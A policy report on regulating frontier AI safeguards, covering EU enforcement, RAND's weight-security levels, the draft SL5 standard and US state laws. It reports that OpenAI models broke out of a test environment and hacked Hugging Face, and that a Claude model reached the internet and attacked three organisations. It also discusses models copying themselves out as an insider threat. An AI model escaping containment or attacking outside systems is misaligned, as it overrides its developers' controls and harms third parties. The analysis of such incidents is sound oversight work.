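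The first serious dispute is about how developers contain their models during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) says that the office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

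A signatory to the Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, one of the members who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post. If that is correct, OpenAI may have published the post before its five days were up, or it may have decided that the Code didn't require a report. If it decided no report was required, the AI Office would have a good reason to specify which incidents signatories must report.

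On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could begin that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson who would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this view some support, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use.

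The Code is clearer on this point, since its Safety and Security chapter covers development before a model goes on sale. The chapter's security measures include isolating models so they can't copy themselves out. OpenAI and Anthropic signed up to this. But the Code is voluntary, so if a court decided the Act didn't apply to the tests, the Commission probably couldn't fine either company just for breaking a promise in the Code.

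If the investigations go ahead, the Commission will have to judge without a harmonised standard whether the two companies' precautions were adequate. A published decision would give other developers their first example of what the Commission considers inadequate. But it would come months after the models had attacked real organisations, and it might offer little guidance on other safeguards, such as biology classifiers.

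## RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 standard

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security, from SL1 to SL5, for protecting a model's weights against theft. Five RAND researchers wrote it with the head of a security company now called Irregular. The levels have no legal force of their own, but Google and Anthropic both refer to them in their safety frameworks, and a group that includes staff from AI companies is turning SL5, the highest level, into a standard.

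Theft of a model's weights matters because it removes most other safeguards at once. Someone with the weights can run the model without its classifiers or account checks, and running a model costs very little compared with training one. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent for about 750 words.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, and four others had previously. Most of the rest came from government security work and the security industry.

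The researchers began by sorting attackers into five classes. Attackers differ in money, skill, staff, equipment and existing access to the target. RAND combined all of this into a single scale, on which each class can do everything that the class below it can. Next, the researchers listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
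- breaking the access controls
- getting around the access controls
- attacks specific to AI systems
- reaching isolated networks or intercepting signals
- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, bribing or pressuring people

The researchers listed an attack if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it was likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

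The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack was for each class. Each score rates a single operation by the most capable attackers in the class against an average technology company. RAND sent the estimates back to the experts for comment and held workshops where they could debate them in person. The published scores are rough summaries of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

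These scores helped RAND decide which security measures belong at which level. For example, if an attack scored 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for the fourth, a company that only wants to stop the third class can ignore the attack, so the defence against it first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 attacks are out of reach for the three weakest classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. RAND then adjusted the lists of measures with the experts, partly because a company needs backups in case some measures fail.

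| Level | Attackers it would probably stop | Some of RAND's sample measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, compulsory outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and disgruntled employees | Tightly restricted access to weights, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
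| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

RAND defines each security level by the attackers it would probably stop. The measures listed for a level, which include those of the levels below it, are only RAND's best estimate of what is needed to stop them. Two companies could therefore reach SL3 with somewhat different measures. A company could also adopt every measure on the SL3 list and still not reach SL3 if it had left a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server.

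RAND describes its lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and expects to correct them. Irregular, a co-author's company, also calls them preliminary in *Securing AI Model Weights*, its web page about the report. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attackers in question, but uses weaker wording for SL5, the top level, where a system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

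This caution is justified, because the experts agreed much less about the higher levels. They broadly accepted the lists for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. On the highest levels, some thought that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impossible. RAND's lists for SL4 and SL5 are compromises between these views.

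In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. It thought the necessary technology might take about five years to develop and deploy, and that companies might not start unless someone pushed them. RAND also listed eight urgent steps, such as giving fewer people access to the weights. It found that frontier developers had not fully carried out these steps, though most were feasible within about a year.

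### How developers refer to the levels

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its framework in February 2025. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), recommends one for each of its critical capability levels, Google's version of capability thresholds. For models that could help cause severe harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+". Google created this level, which RAND does not have, by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2. frontierrisk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as a higher bar than before.

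It is still a lower bar than SL3, where RAND puts defences against insiders and criminal syndicates. Google argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons have few resources, so they are unlikely to be able to steal it. But a criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, giving those people access without having to steal the model themselves. Google mentions leaks as a danger in the same passage.

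Google reasons differently about cyberattacks. It accepts that well-resourced states might want such a model, but thinks that better automated defences could limit the harm and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. This trade-off may be reasonable, but RAND's scale can't show whether it is.

Google also adopts the goals of RAND's levels but not the lists of measures, and it quotes RAND's own disclaimer as the reason. That is a fair reading of RAND, but it leaves an outsider with nothing specific to check. Google can also accept a risk without reaching the recommended level if it judges its security adequate in some other way, for example because it matches the security that other developers apply to similar models. If every developer used that exception, they could all judge the same low level of security to be adequate.

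Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", but only in its column of recommendations for the whole industry. The phrase applies to models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and to models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself. The neighbouring column, on what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, does not include a RAND level. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic promises to cover more uses with protections at least as strong as its existing ones. For automated research, its plans include ambitious projects to find new ways of stopping the best-resourced attackers.

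Anthropic's old policy was stricter. It committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that pausing unilaterally could let less careful developers set the pace. That argument has some force, since a developer that reached SL4 alone would protect the public only from theft of its own model, not a rival's. But it could provide that protection without anyone else's cooperation. Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead.

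OpenAI uses its own terms. Its *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into High and Critical, and the company does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a chapter on security and sets risk tiers for the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test.

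The two companies that name RAND levels recommend quite different security for comparable abilities:

| What the model can do | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest skills or resources cause a catastrophe with biological weapons | SL2+ | Protection against opportunistic theft, with no RAND level |
| Replace rare experts in developing new biological weapons | No separate level | About SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
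| Greatly accelerate AI research | SL3 | About SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
| Automate the work of AI research teams | SL4, which Google says the whole field must adopt | About SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |

The companies define these thresholds differently, so the rows match only roughly, but a shared scale makes the differences visible. If Google had written "strong security" and Anthropic "very strong security", readers could not have compared the two.

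### The level that disappeared from the Code of Practice

For a few months in 2025, it looked as if the EU might adopt a RAND security level as a minimum. The third draft of its Code of Practice, published that March, would have required signatories to meet at least the goal of SL3, or an equivalent, and to aim for SL4 or SL5 where the Code's measures called for it.

The final text from July names no level. Instead, each provider defines a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its security should stop. The goal must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, and account for the current and likely future capabilities of the provider's models. The provider then chooses appropriate measures to meet it.

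The final wording kept RAND's main idea, since a provider still has to describe its security by the attackers it would stop, and it covers roughly the same attackers as SL3. But "outside attackers who don't work for a state" could mean anyone from a teenager to a large criminal syndicate, and the provider decides how capable an attacker to plan for. The AI Office now has to argue that a company's own goal is too low, whereas under the draft it could have told the company that it was below SL3.

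The change may have been a concession to providers, since Google's SL2+ fits the final text better than it would have fitted the draft. The reason may also have been practical. RAND had warned that its lists were not a compliance regime, and a regulator would have had trouble enforcing a level that even RAND's experts disagreed about. As a compromise, the Code could have kept SL3 as a minimum goal and let providers choose the measures, which is how Google uses the scale.

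### A standard for the top level

While the Code dropped RAND's levels, a private group began building a standard on one of them, SL5. The SL5 Task Force started in March 2025 as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. A year later it published version 0.1 of the standard. SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an updated web version dated 4 June, contains 43 controls in 10 families.

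The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They would have the buildings, chips and trained staff ready, so that they could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Task Force does not expect them to operate at that level all the time. The first version therefore covers mainly things that take years to prepare. Security features, for example, can't be added to a chip after it is made.

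*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker as roughly 1,000 skilled people who work for years with up to $1 billion and the backing of a state. Its main case is a company close to automating its own AI research. Such a company could get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, and foreign governments would badly want a copy of that model.

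The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network with no internet connection that holds research systems. Inside it are "weight enclaves", isolated areas for the computers that work directly with the weights. Both layers sit in "Red Zones", hardened rooms that follow an adapted version of the rules for American intelligence facilities.

The controls build on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many entries in the catalogue have blanks for each organisation to fill in. The Task Force fills in some of them for SL5 and adds guidance, so companies that already use the catalogue can see what is new. NIST, the American standards agency, is also writing its own AI versions of these controls.

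### Doors, escorts and background checks

One of NIST's controls calls for access control vestibules, small spaces between two sets of locking doors, at locations the organisation chooses. The SL5 draft specifies every entry and exit point of a Red Zone. It also requires multifactor authentication and sensors that detect a second person trying to slip in behind the first. An inspector could check all of this in an afternoon by walking around the building and trying the doors.

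The Task Force also sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, and only people with the highest clearance may enter a Red Zone unescorted. Two authorised people must be present at all times. If an engineer comes to repair the cooling system, someone with the highest clearance must stay with them throughout, and the company must log what the engineer does. An inspector would need more time to check this control, but could compare the door records with the list of cleared staff.

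The control on screening staff is much harder to judge. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. People in the two highest levels also go through interviews, and the company talks to their references. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. An auditor can confirm that the interviews took place but not that they would have exposed a trained foreign agent. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and think companies may need government help.

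The draft SL5 standard is much more specific than EN 18286, which lets providers choose their own limits for accepting test results. For example, a company that has no vestibule at one of its doors fails, regardless of how its managers assess the risk. But the draft leaves some of the most important numbers blank.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

The most interesting blank in the draft concerns data leaving the weight enclaves. The draft requires hardware that limits this flow, so that even an attacker who has beaten every other defence can't get the weights out in a reasonable time. This can work because frontier models take up terabytes of storage, far more than written answers do.

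Suppose a model's weights fill two terabytes, which is 16 trillion bits, and the hardware lets out one million bits per second. (Both figures are made up.) A thief would need 16 million seconds, or about 185 days, to steal the weights, even if the link carried nothing else. With a limit of 100,000 bits per second, the theft would take about five years. A thief who compressed the weights would need less time, so the company would have to leave a margin.

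This is close to a performance standard, because an inspector can test it by trying to send data out as fast as possible. Thiergart and colleagues list the choice of limit as an open question. The limit depends on the size of the model and on how long the company would take to notice a theft.

The limit would also keep a company from serving a model to millions of users, which takes far more than a million bits per second. The SL5 network allows no outside connections anyway, so a company could not sell public access to a model from inside it. RAND also thought that more research was needed before a model on sale could meet SL5. The draft is therefore mainly a standard for models that a company keeps to itself, and a public model like Claude Fable 5.1 would have to run outside it.

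The requirements could also hinder training. Each enclave must fit in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted disks. Companies that spread one training run over several data centres might find these rules impossible to follow. The Task Force has asked for alternatives.

### Who took part and what is missing

The SL5 Task Force names 19 people who helped and agreed to be thanked publicly, and lists their employers. They include four people from Anthropic, OpenAI's head of security, a former head of security at Google DeepMind and a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also mentions data centre operators and chip providers. Three of the 19 had advised RAND on its 2024 report, so RAND's security levels and the draft SL5 standard partly reflect the views of the same people.

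AI companies were thus as close to the drafting here as they are at JTC 21, and the Task Force has no national bodies to vote on the result. Yet the draft would demand a lot of these companies. It would ban wireless devices from their most important rooms and force them to redesign their data centres. One reason may be that companies don't want a foreign state to steal their models. Security against theft protects the developer's property as well as the public, whereas a misuse classifier mostly protects the public and annoys some customers. Companies also have less reason to weaken a standard that nobody can make them follow. If a law required SL5, the same people might ask to change "shall" to "should". Some of the other participants run security companies, which could gain from strict requirements.

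The Task Force produced its draft in about a year, much faster than JTC 21, but the draft is far from complete. It leaves out most of the ordinary controls that SL5 would need, which later versions are meant to take from existing government rules. It treats an AI model that tries to copy itself to outside systems as a kind of insider threat but includes no measures specifically against this. Companies would have to screen outside data for content designed to corrupt their models, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably against a skilled attacker. Current AI chips lack some of the security features that the draft requires.

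The other large gap is in who decides whether a facility is secure enough. The government decides this for American intelligence facilities, while the SL5 draft leaves it to the company's own head of security or site security manager. The Task Force itself asks whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides some, since a manager who signs a false statement takes a personal risk, but that risk didn't deter PIP's managers.

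### Can anyone verify a claimed level?

Showing that a company falls short of a level is easier than showing that it has reached one. If RAND's SL3 list calls for an insider-threat programme and the company has none, an outsider can reasonably doubt its claim to have reached SL3. But even if the company has everything on the list, the outsider still doesn't know whether a criminal syndicate could get in. RAND recommends using the lists in roughly this way, to see whether a company consistently falls short of what experts expect.

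A company can test its security directly by hiring people to attack it. This works fairly well for the lower levels. RAND's SL3 list includes testing by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design, and such a team can plausibly imitate a criminal group. No testing firm can imitate the attacker SL5 is meant to stop, which is 1,000 people with secret tools and decades of preparation. A company could therefore test a claim to SL2 or SL3, but it would have to support a claim to SL5 by argument.

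Waiting for a theft doesn't help much either. RAND found that most sophisticated intrusions go undiscovered for years, and government experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of never became public.

The companies' own arrangements do not fill the gap. Google says it tries to break into its own security infrastructure and uses the results to improve it. Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its policy, but the review covers procedures, not outcomes. Anthropic's published risk reports describe its security measures, and outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic withholds important details from it. These experts could say whether Anthropic's argument is convincing, but they would be in a much better position if they could also send in a team to attack the systems.

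### When attackers get better tools

AI is changing what each class of attacker can do. Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's scale, warns in the proposal *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers who have fewer resources. In 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face without a criminal syndicate behind them.

RAND's security levels hold up better than its lists of defences as attackers become more capable. Suppose that in 2024 a criminal group could not carry out a certain attack, so the defence against it appeared only at SL4. By 2027 the group has an AI tool that makes the attack easy. SL3 still means security that would probably stop the group, but following the 2024 SL3 list no longer achieves that. A company that promised to meet the SL3 goal must now add the defence, while one that promised to follow the list can keep claiming SL3 without changing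 its security.

So Google has some reason to commit to security goals rather than lists of measures. But its argument for SL2+ gets weaker over time for the same reason. The argument assumes that people with few resources are bad at stealing models, and the models Google wants to protect could make them better at it.

RAND's method could account for such changes if someone repeated the scoring. If experts raised the attack's score for criminal groups above 1, the defence would move down to SL3. Repeating the interviews and workshops every year would probably cost much less than a single large training run. But RAND is a research organisation with no duty to keep its scale up to date, and no regulator has asked anyone else to do so. Defenders will also get better tools, which might cancel out part of the change, though a company has to install its defences everywhere because an attacker needs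 only one way in.

### Who decides which level a model needs

RAND deliberately left the choice of security level to others, explaining that it depends on what the model can do, whether that threatens national security, and whether similar abilities are already available elsewhere. Security experts can say what it takes to stop a criminal syndicate, but not whether a model that helps with virology is dangerous enough to justify the expense.

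RAND took the same position when it extended the scale in July 2026. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) covers the theft of ideas, such as a method that makes training much more efficient. It identifies 44 ways to steal them and proposes five more levels, matched to the same five classes of attacker. RAND calls this framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive". A company can look up what it would take to protect an idea from a foreign intelligence service, but it has to decide for itself which ideas need that much protection.

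The new report also shows how much the scale for weights depends on their large size. Limits on outgoing data can't stop an employee from passing on an important idea in a short conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore rely mainly on dividing up knowledge, so that few people know the whole of an important method. At the highest levels this could mean isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work. Choosing too high a level would slow research, because researchers couldn't talk freely to each other.

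RAND won't say which security level a model needs, and the Code of Practice no longer does, so the choice has gone back to developers. Anthropic doesn't think developers should keep making it. Its policy says that third parties should ideally govern all frontier developers and judge whether their arguments for safety are adequate, and that standards bodies and auditors might do this voluntarily in the meantime. A regulator could start with a table that gives a minimum security level for each dangerous ability. It would have to defend every row, but Google has already published such a table, so writing one is possible.

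### Could misuse safeguards have levels too?

A scale for misuse safeguards could copy RAND's approach and grade safeguards by the people they would probably stop. The lowest level might stop someone who spends an afternoon trying tricks from the internet. The next might stop an amateur who keeps trying for a month, and the third a small team of experts in both biology and AI. The highest might stop a state programme.

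Anthropic has already written something like this scale, though it doesn't call it one. Its industry recommendations on basic biological weapons concern individuals and relatively small teams. For new kinds of weapons, safeguards should make it unlikely that even well-resourced groups can reliably get around them. For automated research, the argument has to cover teams backed by the most powerful states.

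In one respect, misuse safeguards would be easier to grade than security, because inspectors could hire people who match most of these descriptions and give them ordinary customer accounts.

Deciding what counts as a failure would be much harder for safeguards against misuse than for the security of model weights. Whether weights have been stolen is a yes-or-no question, except in some awkward cases where an attacker imitates a model by studying its answers. Help with a weapon comes in degrees, and judges can disagree about how much a model gave, as the experts who rated Mythos 5.1 did. A tester might also extract ten answers that look harmless separately and are dangerous only when combined.

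Security staff also have an advantage because almost nobody needs a copy of the weights, so they can block nearly all access without inconveniencing customers. A classifier has to allow a vaccine researcher's question and block almost the same question from someone who intends harm. A developer could reach the highest level on a misuse scale today by refusing every question about biology, so that scale would also need to measure how much legitimate work a safeguard blocks. RAND's scale doesn't need this second measure, although its higher levels slow down the developer's own staff.

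Finally, one skilled person can find a way past a classifier and post it online, after which amateurs can use it until the developer notices. A misuse level would therefore have to include how quickly the developer finds and closes such gaps. An inspector could also measure this, by sharing a new bypass with a test group and timing how long it keeps working.

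## American laws that point to standards

Google and Anthropic mention RAND's levels in their safety frameworks voluntarily, but since 1 January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and explain in it how they use outside standards. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, imposes this requirement on companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

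### The standards clause in SB 53

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a developer's framework to describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects. The first is building "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework.

The clause therefore requires the developer to disclose and explain something, but it names no standard, makes none binding, and gives a developer that follows one no presumption that its safeguards are adequate. A company could probably comply by writing that it had reviewed the existing standards, found none that suited its models and used its own methods. The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) paraphrases the clause as a duty to describe "alignment with recognized risk-management standards", which makes it sound stricter than it is.

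The fourth subject on the list is how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" (that is, safeguards) when it decides whether to release a model. California's law leaves the developer to judge whether those safeguards are adequate.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A voluntary standard can therefore become enforceable if a developer promises in its framework to follow it.

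This gives developers a reason to promise little. Suppose two companies each have a biology classifier that stops 80 of every 100 expert attempts to get around it. The first company promises in its framework not to release a dangerous model until the classifier stops 95. The second writes in its framework that it "draws on relevant standards". If both release their models, the attorney general can sue the first company but has no obvious case against the second, although the public faces the same risk from both.

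The first company could also lower its target to 80 before the release. It would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, and the embarrassment might deter it more than the fine would. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue limit.

SB 53 rewards conformity in one area, the reporting of serious incidents. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules is then "deemed in compliance" to the extent that it meets them. If it falls short of them, it breaks state law, whereas a European manufacturer that departs from a harmonised standard only loses the presumption of conformity. This approach is much easier to apply to reporting than to safeguards, because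 anyone can check whether a report arrived within the state's 15-day limit.

### How the clause got into the law

CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, shows that legislators added the standards clause late. An earlier version required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an outside auditor every year. Legislators first dropped the audits, then replaced the detailed protocol with the present framework and added the clause on standards. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that, to address opponents' concerns, legislators changed the bill after an earlier vote.

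This looks like a success for the companies, but the auditor would have checked only whether a developer had substantially followed its own protocol, so a company with a weak protocol could have passed every year.

### What developers can point to

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, published in December 2025, covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of the AI system. It also describes what the company would do after a safety incident.

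Anthropic also holds a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard that the European Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act. Schellman Compliance, an accredited certification firm, issued the certificate, and Anthropic hopes it gives the public further assurance. The certificate is better evidence of orderly procedures than Anthropic's own word, but the standard does not set a level that the company's safeguards must meet.

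RAND's scale has levels, but Google and Anthropic refer to them only as recommendations. The attorney general would have little to enforce even if the companies repeated that wording in their California frameworks.

### New York copies the clause

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten subjects as California's law. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the framework requirements were copied from California's. The main difference is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. One vague sentence about relevant standards might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's, though a detailed account of a weak safeguard could satisfy both.

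*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes a stricter bill that New York's legislators had passed by then. The bill required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. "Reasonable" is vague, but a court could have used it to decide that a classifier was too weak. The final version repeals both requirements.

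Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will be able to make rules. The office could perhaps use a rule to define the phrase "in detail". A rule that set a minimum score for classifiers would be harder to defend, since the act is mainly about disclosure.

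AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals have failed while modest ones that "mirror industrial practice" have become law. This helps explain why the state laws closely resemble what the largest developers were already doing.

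### Texas and Colorado reward conformity

Texas and Colorado offered companies a legal benefit for following guidance from NIST. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide to finding, measuring and managing the risks of AI. A companion document, the Generative AI Profile, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI and allows the state's attorney general to seek penalties. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists several safe harbours, or conditions under which a company escapes liability. One covers companies that substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework.

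*Texas Responsible AI Governance Act Enacted*, another legal summary, describes this defence more narrowly. It treats compliance with the NIST profile as one of four ways for a company to discover its own violation, alongside feedback, testing and guidelines from state agencies. If the attorney general finds a violation that a company had missed, following NIST's guidance protects the company from liability on the broad reading but not on the narrow one, which requires the company to have discovered the violation itself.

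The narrow reading is probably right. The passage DLA Piper quotes ends with "an internal review process", which describes a way of finding a violation but makes little sense as part of a general defence. The narrow reading is also better policy, because it rewards a company for finding a fault and not just for having the right documents.

Texas does not review standards before they gain legal effect, as the European Commission does. The defence refers to the latest version of the profile, so NIST can change what Texas companies must do to use it without a vote in Texas. The other frameworks only have to be "recognized", so companies have to argue that theirs qualifies. ISO/IEC 42001 might well qualify.

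Colorado's 2024 act required companies to take reasonable care when they used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that a company could show this care by having a risk management programme consistent with NIST's framework. LawFuel mentions ISO/IEC 42001 as the alternative.

No company ever benefited from this, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before Colorado's 2024 act was due to take effect. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of care, so companies no longer need a way to prove that they met it. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act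 Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

| Law | Outside yardstick | What a company gains by following it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Whatever the developer chooses | No presumption or defence | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Whatever the developer chooses | No presumption or defence | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Texas, H.B. 149 | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework | A defence, probably only for violations it discovers itself | In force |
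| Colorado, 2024 act | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework or ISO/IEC 42001 | A way to show reasonable care | Repealed before it took effect |

### Why a risk-management framework is a weak proxy

NIST's framework lets each organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate. One developer might accept a classifier that misses 5 of every 100 expert attacks, and another might accept one that misses 30. Both could put someone in charge of the risk, measure it, record the results and review them every quarter. A court that asked only whether they had followed the framework would have to treat them alike.

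The framework is also meant for any organisation that uses AI, including banks and hospitals. It can include an instruction to test a system before relying on it, but it can't specify which virology questions a frontier developer's classifier must block.

Following a standard has some value as evidence of ordinary care, and a legal defence for doing so gives small firms a reason to start. That may be a fair exchange for a hiring tool, but it is a poor one for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

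### What NIST has to offer

NIST has two projects that are closer to frontier safeguards. The first is AI 800-1, guidance on managing the risk that people will misuse powerful general-purpose models. NIST published drafts in July 2024 and January 2025, and its web page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS)*, updated in October 2026, still lists the guidance as a draft. The guidance is voluntary and advises developers on how to plan and test for misuse, but it sets no pass mark for a classifier.

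The second project is the set of overlays that page describes. An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to one kind of system. NIST plans five: one for companies that use generative AI, one for predictive AI, two for AI agents and one for AI developers. The developer overlay matters most for frontier models, because the project covers the protection of model weights. But the overlays are about security, so even a finished set would offer little guidance on misuse by paying customers.

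NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026. The most visible change since then is to the project's name, which used to refer to "AI systems". In September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and NIST renamed the project three weeks later. The change is harmless in itself, but a state law that follows NIST's latest version also depends on whoever is president, which is a different danger from capture by industry.

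A developer in California can therefore cite a draft on misuse and an outline on security, neither of which sets a level that safeguards must reach. The private SL5 draft is more specific, but it covers only theft.

### Flexibility and who decides what is adequate

The case for laws like SB 53 is that nobody yet knows enough to write good requirements. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that regulating too early could entrench ineffective policies, while delay leaves the public exposed. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53. The law is meant to ease this problem by making companies disclose evidence that legislators can use later. Anthropic likewise wants "flexible, lightweight requirements that can adapt as consensus best practices emerge".

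SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it, because nobody had to write a standard first. A developer may also cite a NIST draft on the day it appears, while a European standard has no legal effect until the Commission cites it. Voluntary standards themselves may not be finished any sooner, however. AI 800-1 has been a draft for more than two years, while CEN and CENELEC finished EN 18286 in 41 months.

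The objection to SB 53's flexibility is that developers control it. If a university published a much better test for classifiers, the law would let a developer adopt it or ignore it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that the law "lacks updateability". From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of the models and companies that the law covers. The group wants federal agencies to be able to start formal standard-setting and hold companies to the result. These standards could begin with minimum safety measures that the industry already promises.

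Comparing developers' frameworks over several years would help settle whether the flexible approach works. If it does, developers should tighten their promises as tests improve. One early sign suggests otherwise, since Anthropic has already replaced its commitment to pause with a weaker one. Anthropic gave reasons, which is all SB 53 requires for such a change.

### California reconsiders

California has begun to rely less on disclosure. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside checks. According to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations. If someone later sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit by one of these organisations is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. That is weaker than a presumption of conformity, because the court decides how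 much weight to give the audit. The criteria for approving the organisations are due by May 2027. The other law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

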